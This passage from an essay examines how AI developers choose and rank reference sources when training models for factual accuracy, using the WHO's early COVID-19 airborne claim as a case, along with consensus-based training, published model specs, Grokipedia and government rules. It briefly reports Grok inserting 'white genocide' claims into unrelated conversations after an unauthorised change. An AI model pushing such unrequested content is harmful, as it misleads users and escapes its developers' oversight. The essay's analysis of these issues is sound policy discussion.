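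The models then shifted politically on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment. On a scale from 0 to 1, one version moved an average of 0.186 to the right and the other moved 0.168 to the left. Even a version with balanced answers ended up to the right of the original model. The shifts were smaller on the open model Gemma 3, at 0.04 and 0.09.

A source hierarchy could have a similar effect, since a developer who always ranks one school of economists first would also get many defensible answers that lean the same way. But Graham and colleagues had a language model write each set of answers from a consistent viewpoint, and real reference sources are rarely so uniform. They also trained their models to imitate the answers, not to earn a reward. When they mixed in an equal amount of ordinary training data, the left-leaning model kept about half of its shift, and the right-leaning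 one still differed significantly in only two of ten categories. Developers who mix factuality training with other tasks may therefore see a smaller shift.

Graham and colleagues also trained a model on accurate answers about food safety, which is closer to Fulay and colleagues' experiment. The model became slightly less credulous about health, alternative medicine and science, but it shifted even more on control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. It may therefore have mainly learned a drier manner.

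*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning changes models' scores on a popular political questionnaire, but that the political content of the fine-tuning data makes no difference. Some apparent political shifts may therefore come from fine-tuning itself, or from a questionnaire that measures politics badly.

Training can also unintentionally change whose claims a model accepts. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) showed models claims rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, presented as social media posts, and varied the poster's age, education, job and other details. After training with an open recipe called Tülu 3, two models became more likely to call a claim false when the poster was, for example, a line cook rather than an accountant. The change was under one percentage point. Meta's own training of the same base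 model had no such effect, and none of seven commercial models was more likely to call claims false when the poster had a lower-status job.

Source hierarchies would be fairly simple to test directly. Researchers could train the same model twice on the same questions, reversing which of two good sources takes priority where they conflict, and then compare the two versions on subjects that neither source covers. They could also measure how often each version mentions a disagreement. If the two differed only on the questions they were trained on, the third step of the argument would look much weaker.

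### Do users see only one view?

On well-known political issues, current chatbots usually present more than one side. The LessWrong forum post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* reran a Washington Post audit in which Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43.3% of its answers. The rerun found 38.0% with the Post's system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a question), 16.7% without the prompt's word limit, and 9.3% without the prompt. Also leaving out fringe questions reduced the figure to zero. On the remaining questions, GPT-5.5 gave both sides in 81.1% of its answers and only the left's in 15.8%.

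Leaving out fringe questions is reasonable, but deciding which questions are fringe is much the same as deciding what is settled. A model can also present both sides and still favour one. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in models' answers. Many of the models could take a more neutral stance when prompted, and more users trusted the result.

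Disputes that few people think of as political may be a bigger problem, since developers have less reason to check for one-sided answers there. In Cattan and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Flash usually failed to describe such disagreements properly unless prompted to look for them.

### When the top source was wrong about COVID-19

On 28 March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) posted on Twitter: "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." It said the virus spread mainly in droplets from coughs, sneezes and speech, which were too heavy to hang in the air.

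Many scientists who study airborne particles disagreed. On 6 July, a journal published an appeal, supported by 239 scientists, that urged health authorities to recognise that people could catch the virus from small particles that stay in the air. Three days later, the WHO accepted that it couldn't rule this out in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms. It stated in its public guidance at the end of April 2021 that the virus could spread this way, and used the word "airborne" there that December.

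Part of the dispute was about that word. Specialists in infection control often reserved it for diseases such as measles, which can spread over long distances in tiny particles. Most readers of the post would have taken it in a simpler sense, and a verifier would apply that simpler sense too.

Suppose a developer had put the WHO at the top of a source hierarchy. These are the verdicts a verifier would probably have given at each date:

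| Answer | March 2020 | July 2020 | April 2021 | December 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 is not airborne. | True | Unclear | False | False |
| It may spread through the air in crowded, stuffy rooms. | False | True | True | True |
| It spreads through the air. | False | Unsupported | True | True |

The virus spread in the same way throughout. In March, the reward would have penalised even the cautious second answer, so a model that had learned to hedge would have been trained to stop hedging. From the false label that the virus doesn't travel through the air, the model could also have soundly reasoned that opening a window does little, and that washing hands and standing a metre apart should be enough. It could have reached these conclusions even if its training included no questions about windows.

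Users would have kept getting the March answer after the page was corrected in July, until a developer noticed the change, found the affected labels and trained the model again.

Companies adopted rules of this kind for people's posts rather than models' answers. In May 2020, YouTube published a policy against videos that contradicted medical information about COVID-19 from the WHO or local health authorities, including information about how it spread. Under that wording, a video saying the virus was airborne could have broken the rules, whether or not moderators ever removed one.

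### The case for deferring anyway

The airborne case shows that deference can fail, but a developer who abandons it still has to use some other source. In the same months, the WHO correctly told people that 5G networks don't spread the virus and that garlic and hot baths don't prevent infection. A verifier with no ranking would have checked the same claims against whatever pages a search returned, at a time when false cures were circulating widely.

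Suppose a health agency gets 960 of 1,000 claims right, and unranked pages get 850 right. Following the agency then produces 40 errors instead of 150. Critics will remember some of those 40, but the 110 errors avoided will get little attention.

It may seem better to follow the agency except when the model has good reason to think it is wrong. Suppose the model catches three-quarters of the agency's errors, which would be impressive, and wrongly objects to 5% of its correct statements:

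| Rule | Errors in 1,000 claims |
|---|---|
| Follow unranked pages | 150 |
| Always follow the agency | 40 |
| Follow the agency unless the model objects | 58 |

The model fixes 30 errors and adds 48. To reduce the total number of errors, it would have to object wrongly to fewer than about 3% of the correct statements. The more accurate the source, the harder it is to improve on by second-guessing it. In March 2020, the people who disagreed with the WHO included experts on airborne particles as well as people selling cures, and a model would have had to tell them apart.

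This is a strong argument, and I think it defeats any proposal to treat all sources alike.

The agency's overall accuracy is a weaker argument for stating its view as fact, because its errors are not spread evenly. An agency that is right 96% of the time overall may do much worse on a disease that is three months old, when there is little evidence and mistakes can do great harm. Counting errors also gives a mistake about how a pandemic spreads the same weight as a mistake about garlic.

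If many chatbots treat the same agency as their top-ranked source, they will all repeat its mistakes, and comparing their answers won't reveal them. Mistakes in unranked pages are more scattered, so a reader who compares several pages may notice that they disagree. Specialists who could correct the agency may also find it harder to get people to consider their view if models describe it as false.

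A verifier can rank sources without discarding the lower ones, which sometimes contain the evidence, as Ge and colleagues found. It can take its verdict from the agency and still keep the dissenting pages as a sign that the matter is disputed.

A developer could therefore keep most of the benefit of deference by changing how the model states the answer. In March 2020, a model could have said, "The WHO says that COVID-19 is not airborne, but the evidence is still limited." That would have passed on the agency's advice without stating it as fact. The model should still state settled facts plainly, so it needs a rule for when to attribute a claim. Waiting for qualified scientists to object in a journal would have gained only three days in this case. A rule based on how new the question was and how little had been measured would have applied from the start.

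## Who should choose the sources, and by what procedure?

No single body has a good claim to choose the sources for every subject. In practice developers have to choose because they run the training, but they should rank sources separately for each subject, publish the rankings and let outsiders challenge them. OpenAI and Anthropic publish general principles about evidence instead of rankings, while the governments of the United States and China have begun to set their own requirements.

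Some questions need no ranking, because something other than a publisher's word can settle them.

### Questions that need no trusted source

The proof checker Lean accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it or where it was published. Developers can similarly check code by running tests. People still choose the tests and the exact statement to prove, and they can choose badly. But two people who distrust each other can run the same check and get the same result.

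Forecasts take longer to settle, but nobody has to write an answer key in advance. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that a bill will pass by June. Its squared-error penalty is 0.04 if the bill passes and 0.64 if it fails. In 2025 Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. It became about as accurate as OpenAI's o1 and better calibrated.

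Even then, someone has to report what happened. In 2025 traders on the prediction market Polymarket bet more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He came to a NATO summit in a dark jacket and matching trousers, which several news outlets called a suit, but the market settled on "no". The market's rules relied on a consensus of credible reporting, so the traders argued about which reports were credible.

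| Question | What can settle it | What still depends on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Is this theorem true? | A proof checker | Whether the formal statement matches the question |
| Does this program work? | Running it | Whether the tests cover the intended use |
| Who will win the election? | Waiting | The official count |
| Does this drug lower blood pressure? | Another trial | The report of that trial |
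| Why did the First World War start? | Nothing comparable | Documents, and historians' reading of them |

Chatterji and colleagues (2025) found that about 4% of the ChatGPT messages they studied concerned programming and 3% mathematical calculation. About 18% asked for specific information and 6% for advice on health, fitness or self-care. If these four categories stand for the factual questions, the last two, which depend on what somebody has written or reported, make up roughly three-quarters of them.

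That estimate could be much too high or much too low. Many requests for information have answers that no good source disputes, and companies that use models through other products ask for far more code. But most questions about history, medicine, politics and current events clearly need sources.

### Can models check one another?

Some researchers try to avoid relying on either sources or outcomes by rewarding agreement. In test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, a model answers each question many times and gets a reward for each answer that matches its most common one. This more than doubled a small model's score on a hard mathematics contest, although nobody gave it the right answers.

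Wen and colleagues (2025) developed a more elaborate method for labelling a set of unlabelled statements as true or false. Their program searches for labels that don't contradict one another and that a model can predict from the other labels. On TruthfulQA, training on these labels worked about as well as training on the correct ones.

The likely reason is that the model had already learned the difference between common misconceptions and facts from its pretraining text. Wen and colleagues also tested the method on a distinction the model had no reason to have learned, an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, and it did no better than guessing. Like the probes that read a model's hidden states, the method can only bring out what a model already represents.

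Rewarding models for agreement also rewards shared mistakes. Suppose a model can answer a question correctly, but 70% of the models it is compared with repeat a popular misconception and the other 30% answer correctly. If it earns a point for matching a randomly chosen peer, it gets 0.3 points on average for the right answer and 0.7 for the misconception, so training would teach it to repeat the misconception.

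Prelec, Seung and McCoy published a partial remedy in 2017. They ask each person for an answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, as many people wrongly believe.

With invented numbers, suppose 65% say yes and expect 80% of people to agree with them. The other 35% know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they also know about the misconception, so they expect 75% to say yes. The average prediction for "no" is

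0.65 × 0.20 + 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.22

The actual share is 0.35, so "no" wins despite being the minority answer.

The method works only if a minority of models can identify both the truth and the common error. That minority doesn't exist if every model learned the same error from the same websites. Berti-Equille's six Llama agents, for example, shared many of their mistakes. A developer who rewards a model for agreeing with others is also using those models' training texts as reference sources, without naming them.

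Disagreement between models is more useful than agreement. A developer can use it to decide which claims to send to a person, and measuring it takes very few resources.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

For the questions that remain, developers already make the choice, and two of them have published the principles they want their models to follow.

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith write that Anthropic wants Claude's confidence to reflect evidence and sound reasoning, even when that is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". Anthropic also wants Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to. But it wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, because Claude talks with so many people that doing so could homogenise opinion.

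In March 2020, this principle would have allowed a model to doubt the WHO's statement that COVID-19 was not airborne, but second-guessing a very accurate source can easily add more errors than it removes. Training would also still need a reference source. A model rewarded for agreeing with years of one agency's statements will probably rate that agency's claims as well supported, and the high confidence it reports will match its own estimate.

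OpenAI (2025) gives sources a more explicit role in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. On factual questions, the model should provide "evidence-based information from reliable sources". Where there are several significant views, the model should "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support".

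The Model Spec's section on objectivity is close to Wikipedia's rule of due weight, but it names no source and gives no test of reliability. Wikipedia's editors have published hundreds of ratings that show what they mean by "reliable". The section also combines two standards, wide acceptance and good evidence, without settling which should count for more when they conflict. In March 2020, for example, the WHO's view of how COVID-19 spreads had wider acceptance, while specialists in airborne particles arguably had better evidence.

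OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since then, with a large rewrite on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, describes a document reorganised around five values. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new text with an earlier one and finds them similar in philosophy and practice.

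Who may change the default matters as much as what the default is. In the 2025 text, developers building on OpenAI's models could replace the objective view with another one. In OpenAI's example, a developer told the model to oppose affirmative action, and the company acknowledged that the user might not know about the instruction. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that only an explicit instruction should change the model's factual stance, so that the change is visible. OpenAI also promises never to use system prompts to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT.

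The promise about system prompts is useful, but it doesn't cover source hierarchies. A reward that always favours one agency trains that slant into the model itself, without any system prompt. A developer can also do this unintentionally.

The arguments for letting developers choose the sources are mostly practical. Developers can correct a bad label quickly, they employ people who understand the training, and any other body would have to work through them. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from research, safety, policy, legal and other teams approve the final text. The company says public comments have led to many changes.

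The main objection is that the public can comment but has no say in the decision, even though hundreds of millions of people get the answers. Competition weakens this objection only a little, because users can switch to another company but can't compare rankings that nobody has published.

Published principles also describe an aim that models may not fully meet. In OpenAI's own tests, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for compliance with the Model Spec. Those scores cover the whole document, so they are weak evidence of how the models treat sources.

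### An encyclopedia written by a model

Elon Musk's company xAI has instead built a new reference source. In June 2025 Musk said xAI would use its model, Grok, to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", then retrain Grok on the result. In October 2025 the company launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia whose articles Grok writes. Readers can suggest corrections, which Grok accepts or rejects.

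It is reasonable to want a second encyclopedia. A small, unrepresentative group writes much of Wikipedia, its news citations lean towards outlets with liberal followings, and a model can read far more than volunteers can. A verifier could also compare two independent encyclopedias to find where they disagree.

Grokipedia isn't independent enough of Wikipedia to corroborate it. Triedman and Mantzarlis compared nearly all of Grokipedia with Wikipedia soon after its launch and found that much of the text was highly derivative. If both encyclopedias give the same date for a battle, Grokipedia may have copied it from Wikipedia. The articles differed most on elected officials and controversial topics, where good sourcing is most important, though a shared source would have been the least concern.

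Triedman and Mantzarlis also found that Grokipedia cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors rate as unreliable or have blacklisted. Outside researchers' quality ratings gave similar results, which weakens the objection Musk's supporters could make that this judges Grokipedia by its rival's standards. Grokipedia's citations included dozens to the conspiracy site InfoWars and the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront. Yasseri and Mohammadi found that Grokipedia's articles were longer than Wikipedia's but had fewer references per word. Both studies describe the site's first weeks, and xAI has revised it since.

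Musk's plan to retrain on the rewritten text would create circular sourcing within a single company, and better citations would not fix that. A model can delete only the errors it can detect. If Grok has learned the wrong release date for a television series, it will write that date into the encyclopedia, and the next Grok will learn it from what looks like a reference work.

### What governments require

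In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells US agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Under the first, "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

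The White House budget office followed with a memo in December 2025 that gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The memo mostly requires documents from vendors: an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model such as a model card, and guidance for users. Vendors must also provide a way to report outputs that break the principles. If a vendor breaks the terms and fails to fix the problem, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

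Neither text names a reference source, so an official could not use them to decide whether a model's answer about moderate drinking was "truth-seeking". An answer that described the disagreement would fit the clause on uncertainty well, though.

A government is entitled to specify what it buys, and the order doesn't regulate models sold to anyone else. But the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of ideological dogma, so the government has decided one contested matter while asking for neutrality on the rest. Companies usually train one model for many customers, so a vendor that fears losing federal contracts might change the answers everyone gets. The order reduces this risk by letting vendors comply with the neutrality principle if they disclose information such as system prompts and test results. However, disclosure to an agency doesn't help the public much unless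 the agency publishes the information.

China's government controls the sources much more directly. Its rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and to improve the accuracy of their training data. A technical document from February 2024 set numerical thresholds for these requirements, and a national standard that took effect in November 2025 kept much of it. Developers must sample a source before they collect it and reject it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. They must also test the model on at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

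"Harmful" here includes content that damages the country's image or undermines national unity, so an accurate report can count against the site that published it.

The Cyberspace Administration of China keeps a legally binding list of the news outlets whose reports other websites may republish. Its rules on synthetic media apply the same restriction to news made with AI. The 2021 list had 1,358 outlets and left out Caixin, a financial magazine known for its investigations.

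Defenders of such rules can point out that a false rumour in a popular chatbot could cause a panic, and that companies answer to shareholders while governments are responsible for public order. That is a reason to make someone accountable for the sources, but a poor reason to let a government choose sources that might embarrass it. Checking an answer about rice against a food agency's page is sensible where people are free to publish evidence that the agency is wrong. The page loses much of its value as evidence if the government decides who may contradict it.

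### An outside judge

*Truthful AI*, a 2021 paper by Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, proposes institutions that would judge AI systems' truthfulness. Some would test and certify systems before release. Others would rule on complaints about what systems told people after release, much as regulators handle complaints about advertising.

Evans and colleagues want these bodies to look for negligent falsehoods, which are statements that an AI system of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false, rather than punish every false statement. This standard deals fairly well with outdated sources. A model that in 2024 gave 2.371 as the best known limit on matrix multiplication wasn't negligent, but a model with web search that gives the same figure today probably is.

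The airborne case is harder. A model that repeated the WHO's claim in March 2020 that COVID-19 was not airborne had an excellent source, so a judge might excuse it. But a careful system could have noticed that the evidence was thin, and the judge would have to decide how much care to expect. Under this standard, the judge asks what a competent system should have doubted rather than what was true, which is often an easier question to answer.

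The main objection, which Evans and colleagues raise themselves, is that a political faction could capture the judge and use it for censorship or propaganda. Capturing one body is easier than capturing a thousand publishers. The reply is to set up several bodies with narrow remits, public reasoning and a right of appeal, and to start with clear cases. For example, a medical body could rule on drug doses but have no power over election coverage. Outside judges could also look for side effects that a developer has little reason to publicise, such as the political lean that Fulay and colleagues found in reward models trained on factual data.

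Narrow remits don't help with disputes inside a profession. If the medical body is divided on alcohol, its most useful ruling is that the question is disputed.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes on X has no appointed judge. To find the notes that people with different viewpoints rate as helpful, a program predicts each rating by adding four terms:

predicted rating = *μ* + *h*ᵤ + *h*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

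Here *μ* is the average for all ratings, and *h*ᵤ is higher for people who rate generously. The product *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ captures viewpoint and is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way. The remaining term, *h*ₙ, is the helpfulness that viewpoint doesn't explain. In the basic version, X shows a note if *h*ₙ reaches about 0.40.

Suppose raters fall into two camps, with *f*ᵤ at +1 and −1, and the usual rating is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. These are simplified figures that leave out some penalties in the real program:

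| Note | Average rating from camp A | Average rating from camp B | *f*ₙ | *h*ₙ | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | No |
| Bridging | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.45 | Yes |

If camp A supplied 90 of every 100 ratings, the partisan note's plain average would be 0.82, but its *h*ₙ would still be 0.10 because the program attributes the high ratings to viewpoint. One side therefore can't win just by outnumbering the other, as it can in majority votes and some Wikipedia discussions.

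The notes that get published are usually accurate. Allen and colleagues had medical experts check 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines, and the experts judged about 97% of them accurate. But the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found in 2025 that more than 90% of proposed notes are never published.

Agreement between opposing camps doesn't guarantee that a note is true, because both camps can share a mistake. One camp can also block a correct note indefinitely, but that leaves the claim unlabeled rather than wrongly labeled. A developer could use approved notes as labels and treat the remaining claims as unsettled, as long as nobody reads "unsettled" as "false".

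A more practical worry is that chatbots may reduce the supply of notes. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) cites preliminary work that linked the arrival of the Grok and Perplexity chatbots on X with lower use of Community Notes. If people ask a chatbot instead of writing a correction, the chatbot's developers lose a source of labels.

### Letting users choose

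Another option is to publish several sets of reference sources and let each user pick one. This respects people's judgment and avoids a single official version. The usual objection is that people will choose the set that fits their politics.

Liberals and conservatives mostly choose sources that share their politics, according to He and colleagues, who built two fact-checking chatbots on GPT-5.1. One could search only left-leaning outlets such as The Guardian and MSNBC, and the other only right-leaning ones such as Fox News and Breitbart. Each also had instructions to reflect its side's principles. In one experiment, 293 Americans saw examples of the outlets and chose a chatbot. Among them, 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates chose the left-leaning chatbot, and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

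The result was less damaging than this might suggest. Both chatbots gave the correct verdict on most headlines:

| Headlines | Left chatbot correct | Right chatbot correct |
|---|---|---|
| True | 88–91% | 80–86% |
| False | 90–91% | 85–91% |

People also updated their views when the chatbot's politics differed from their own, and in most cases the mismatch made only a small difference. In the other experiment, where 412 people used both chatbots, a correct verdict on a true headline raised trust in that headline by an average of 0.93 points on a five-point scale. Wrongly calling a true headline false lowered trust by 0.96 points, so the harm from a bad source set can be about as large as the benefit from a good one.

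Both chatbots had to cite fact-checkers such as Snopes where they could, which probably kept their accuracy up. He and colleagues didn't test versions without this rule, so the size of its effect is unknown. Their answer key also came from fact-checkers, Reuters and the Associated Press, so someone who distrusts those sources would distrust the accuracy figures too.

The answer to the objection is therefore to limit the choice. Every set could share a core of sources for well-established facts, and users could choose among the rest. This would work for the question about rice, where a cautious reader might prefer the British limit and a thriftier one the limit from New Zealand. It works much less well for vaccines, because a person who picks a bad source set can give measles to someone else's child.

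Letting users choose the ranking of sources is also technically difficult, because a model that has learned one ranking through rewards can't switch to another when a user changes a setting. The developer would have to apply the user's choice when the model searches, or train the model to answer under several named rankings.

### Publishing the ranking

Whoever chooses the sources, the developer could publish which ones prevail on which subjects, the date of the copy used of each source, what the verifier does when sources conflict, and how many claims each rule affected. None of the other procedures works well without this, because outsiders need to see a ranking to challenge it.

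xAI's history shows how even limited disclosure can help. In May 2025, after what the company called an unauthorised change, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts. That July, reporters could therefore read a new instruction to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". An instruction like that amounts to a crude source ranking, and without the published prompts people could only have guessed at it from Grok's answers.

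Existing law doesn't go this far. The European Union requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the official template calls for large companies to list the top 10% of the web domains they collected, by amount of content. That list shows which sites supplied the most text, but not which site a verifier relies on when two of them disagree.

Publishing the ranking of sources would also help manipulators. Someone who knows a developer trusts a certain trade journal on pesticides has a reason to place articles in it. But a determined manipulator can already work out much of the ranking by asking the model thousands of questions, which an ordinary reader can't do. Wikipedia's list of sources has been public for years, and its openness helps editors notice when a site such as CNET changes hands and gets worse.

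Such a document could be useful even if few users read it. Few people read a food company's inspection reports, but journalists, rivals and the people with most at stake do. New Zealand's food safety officials, for example, could learn from the document that a developer was using a British page to mark their advice as false, and ask the developer to use their own page for questions from New Zealand.
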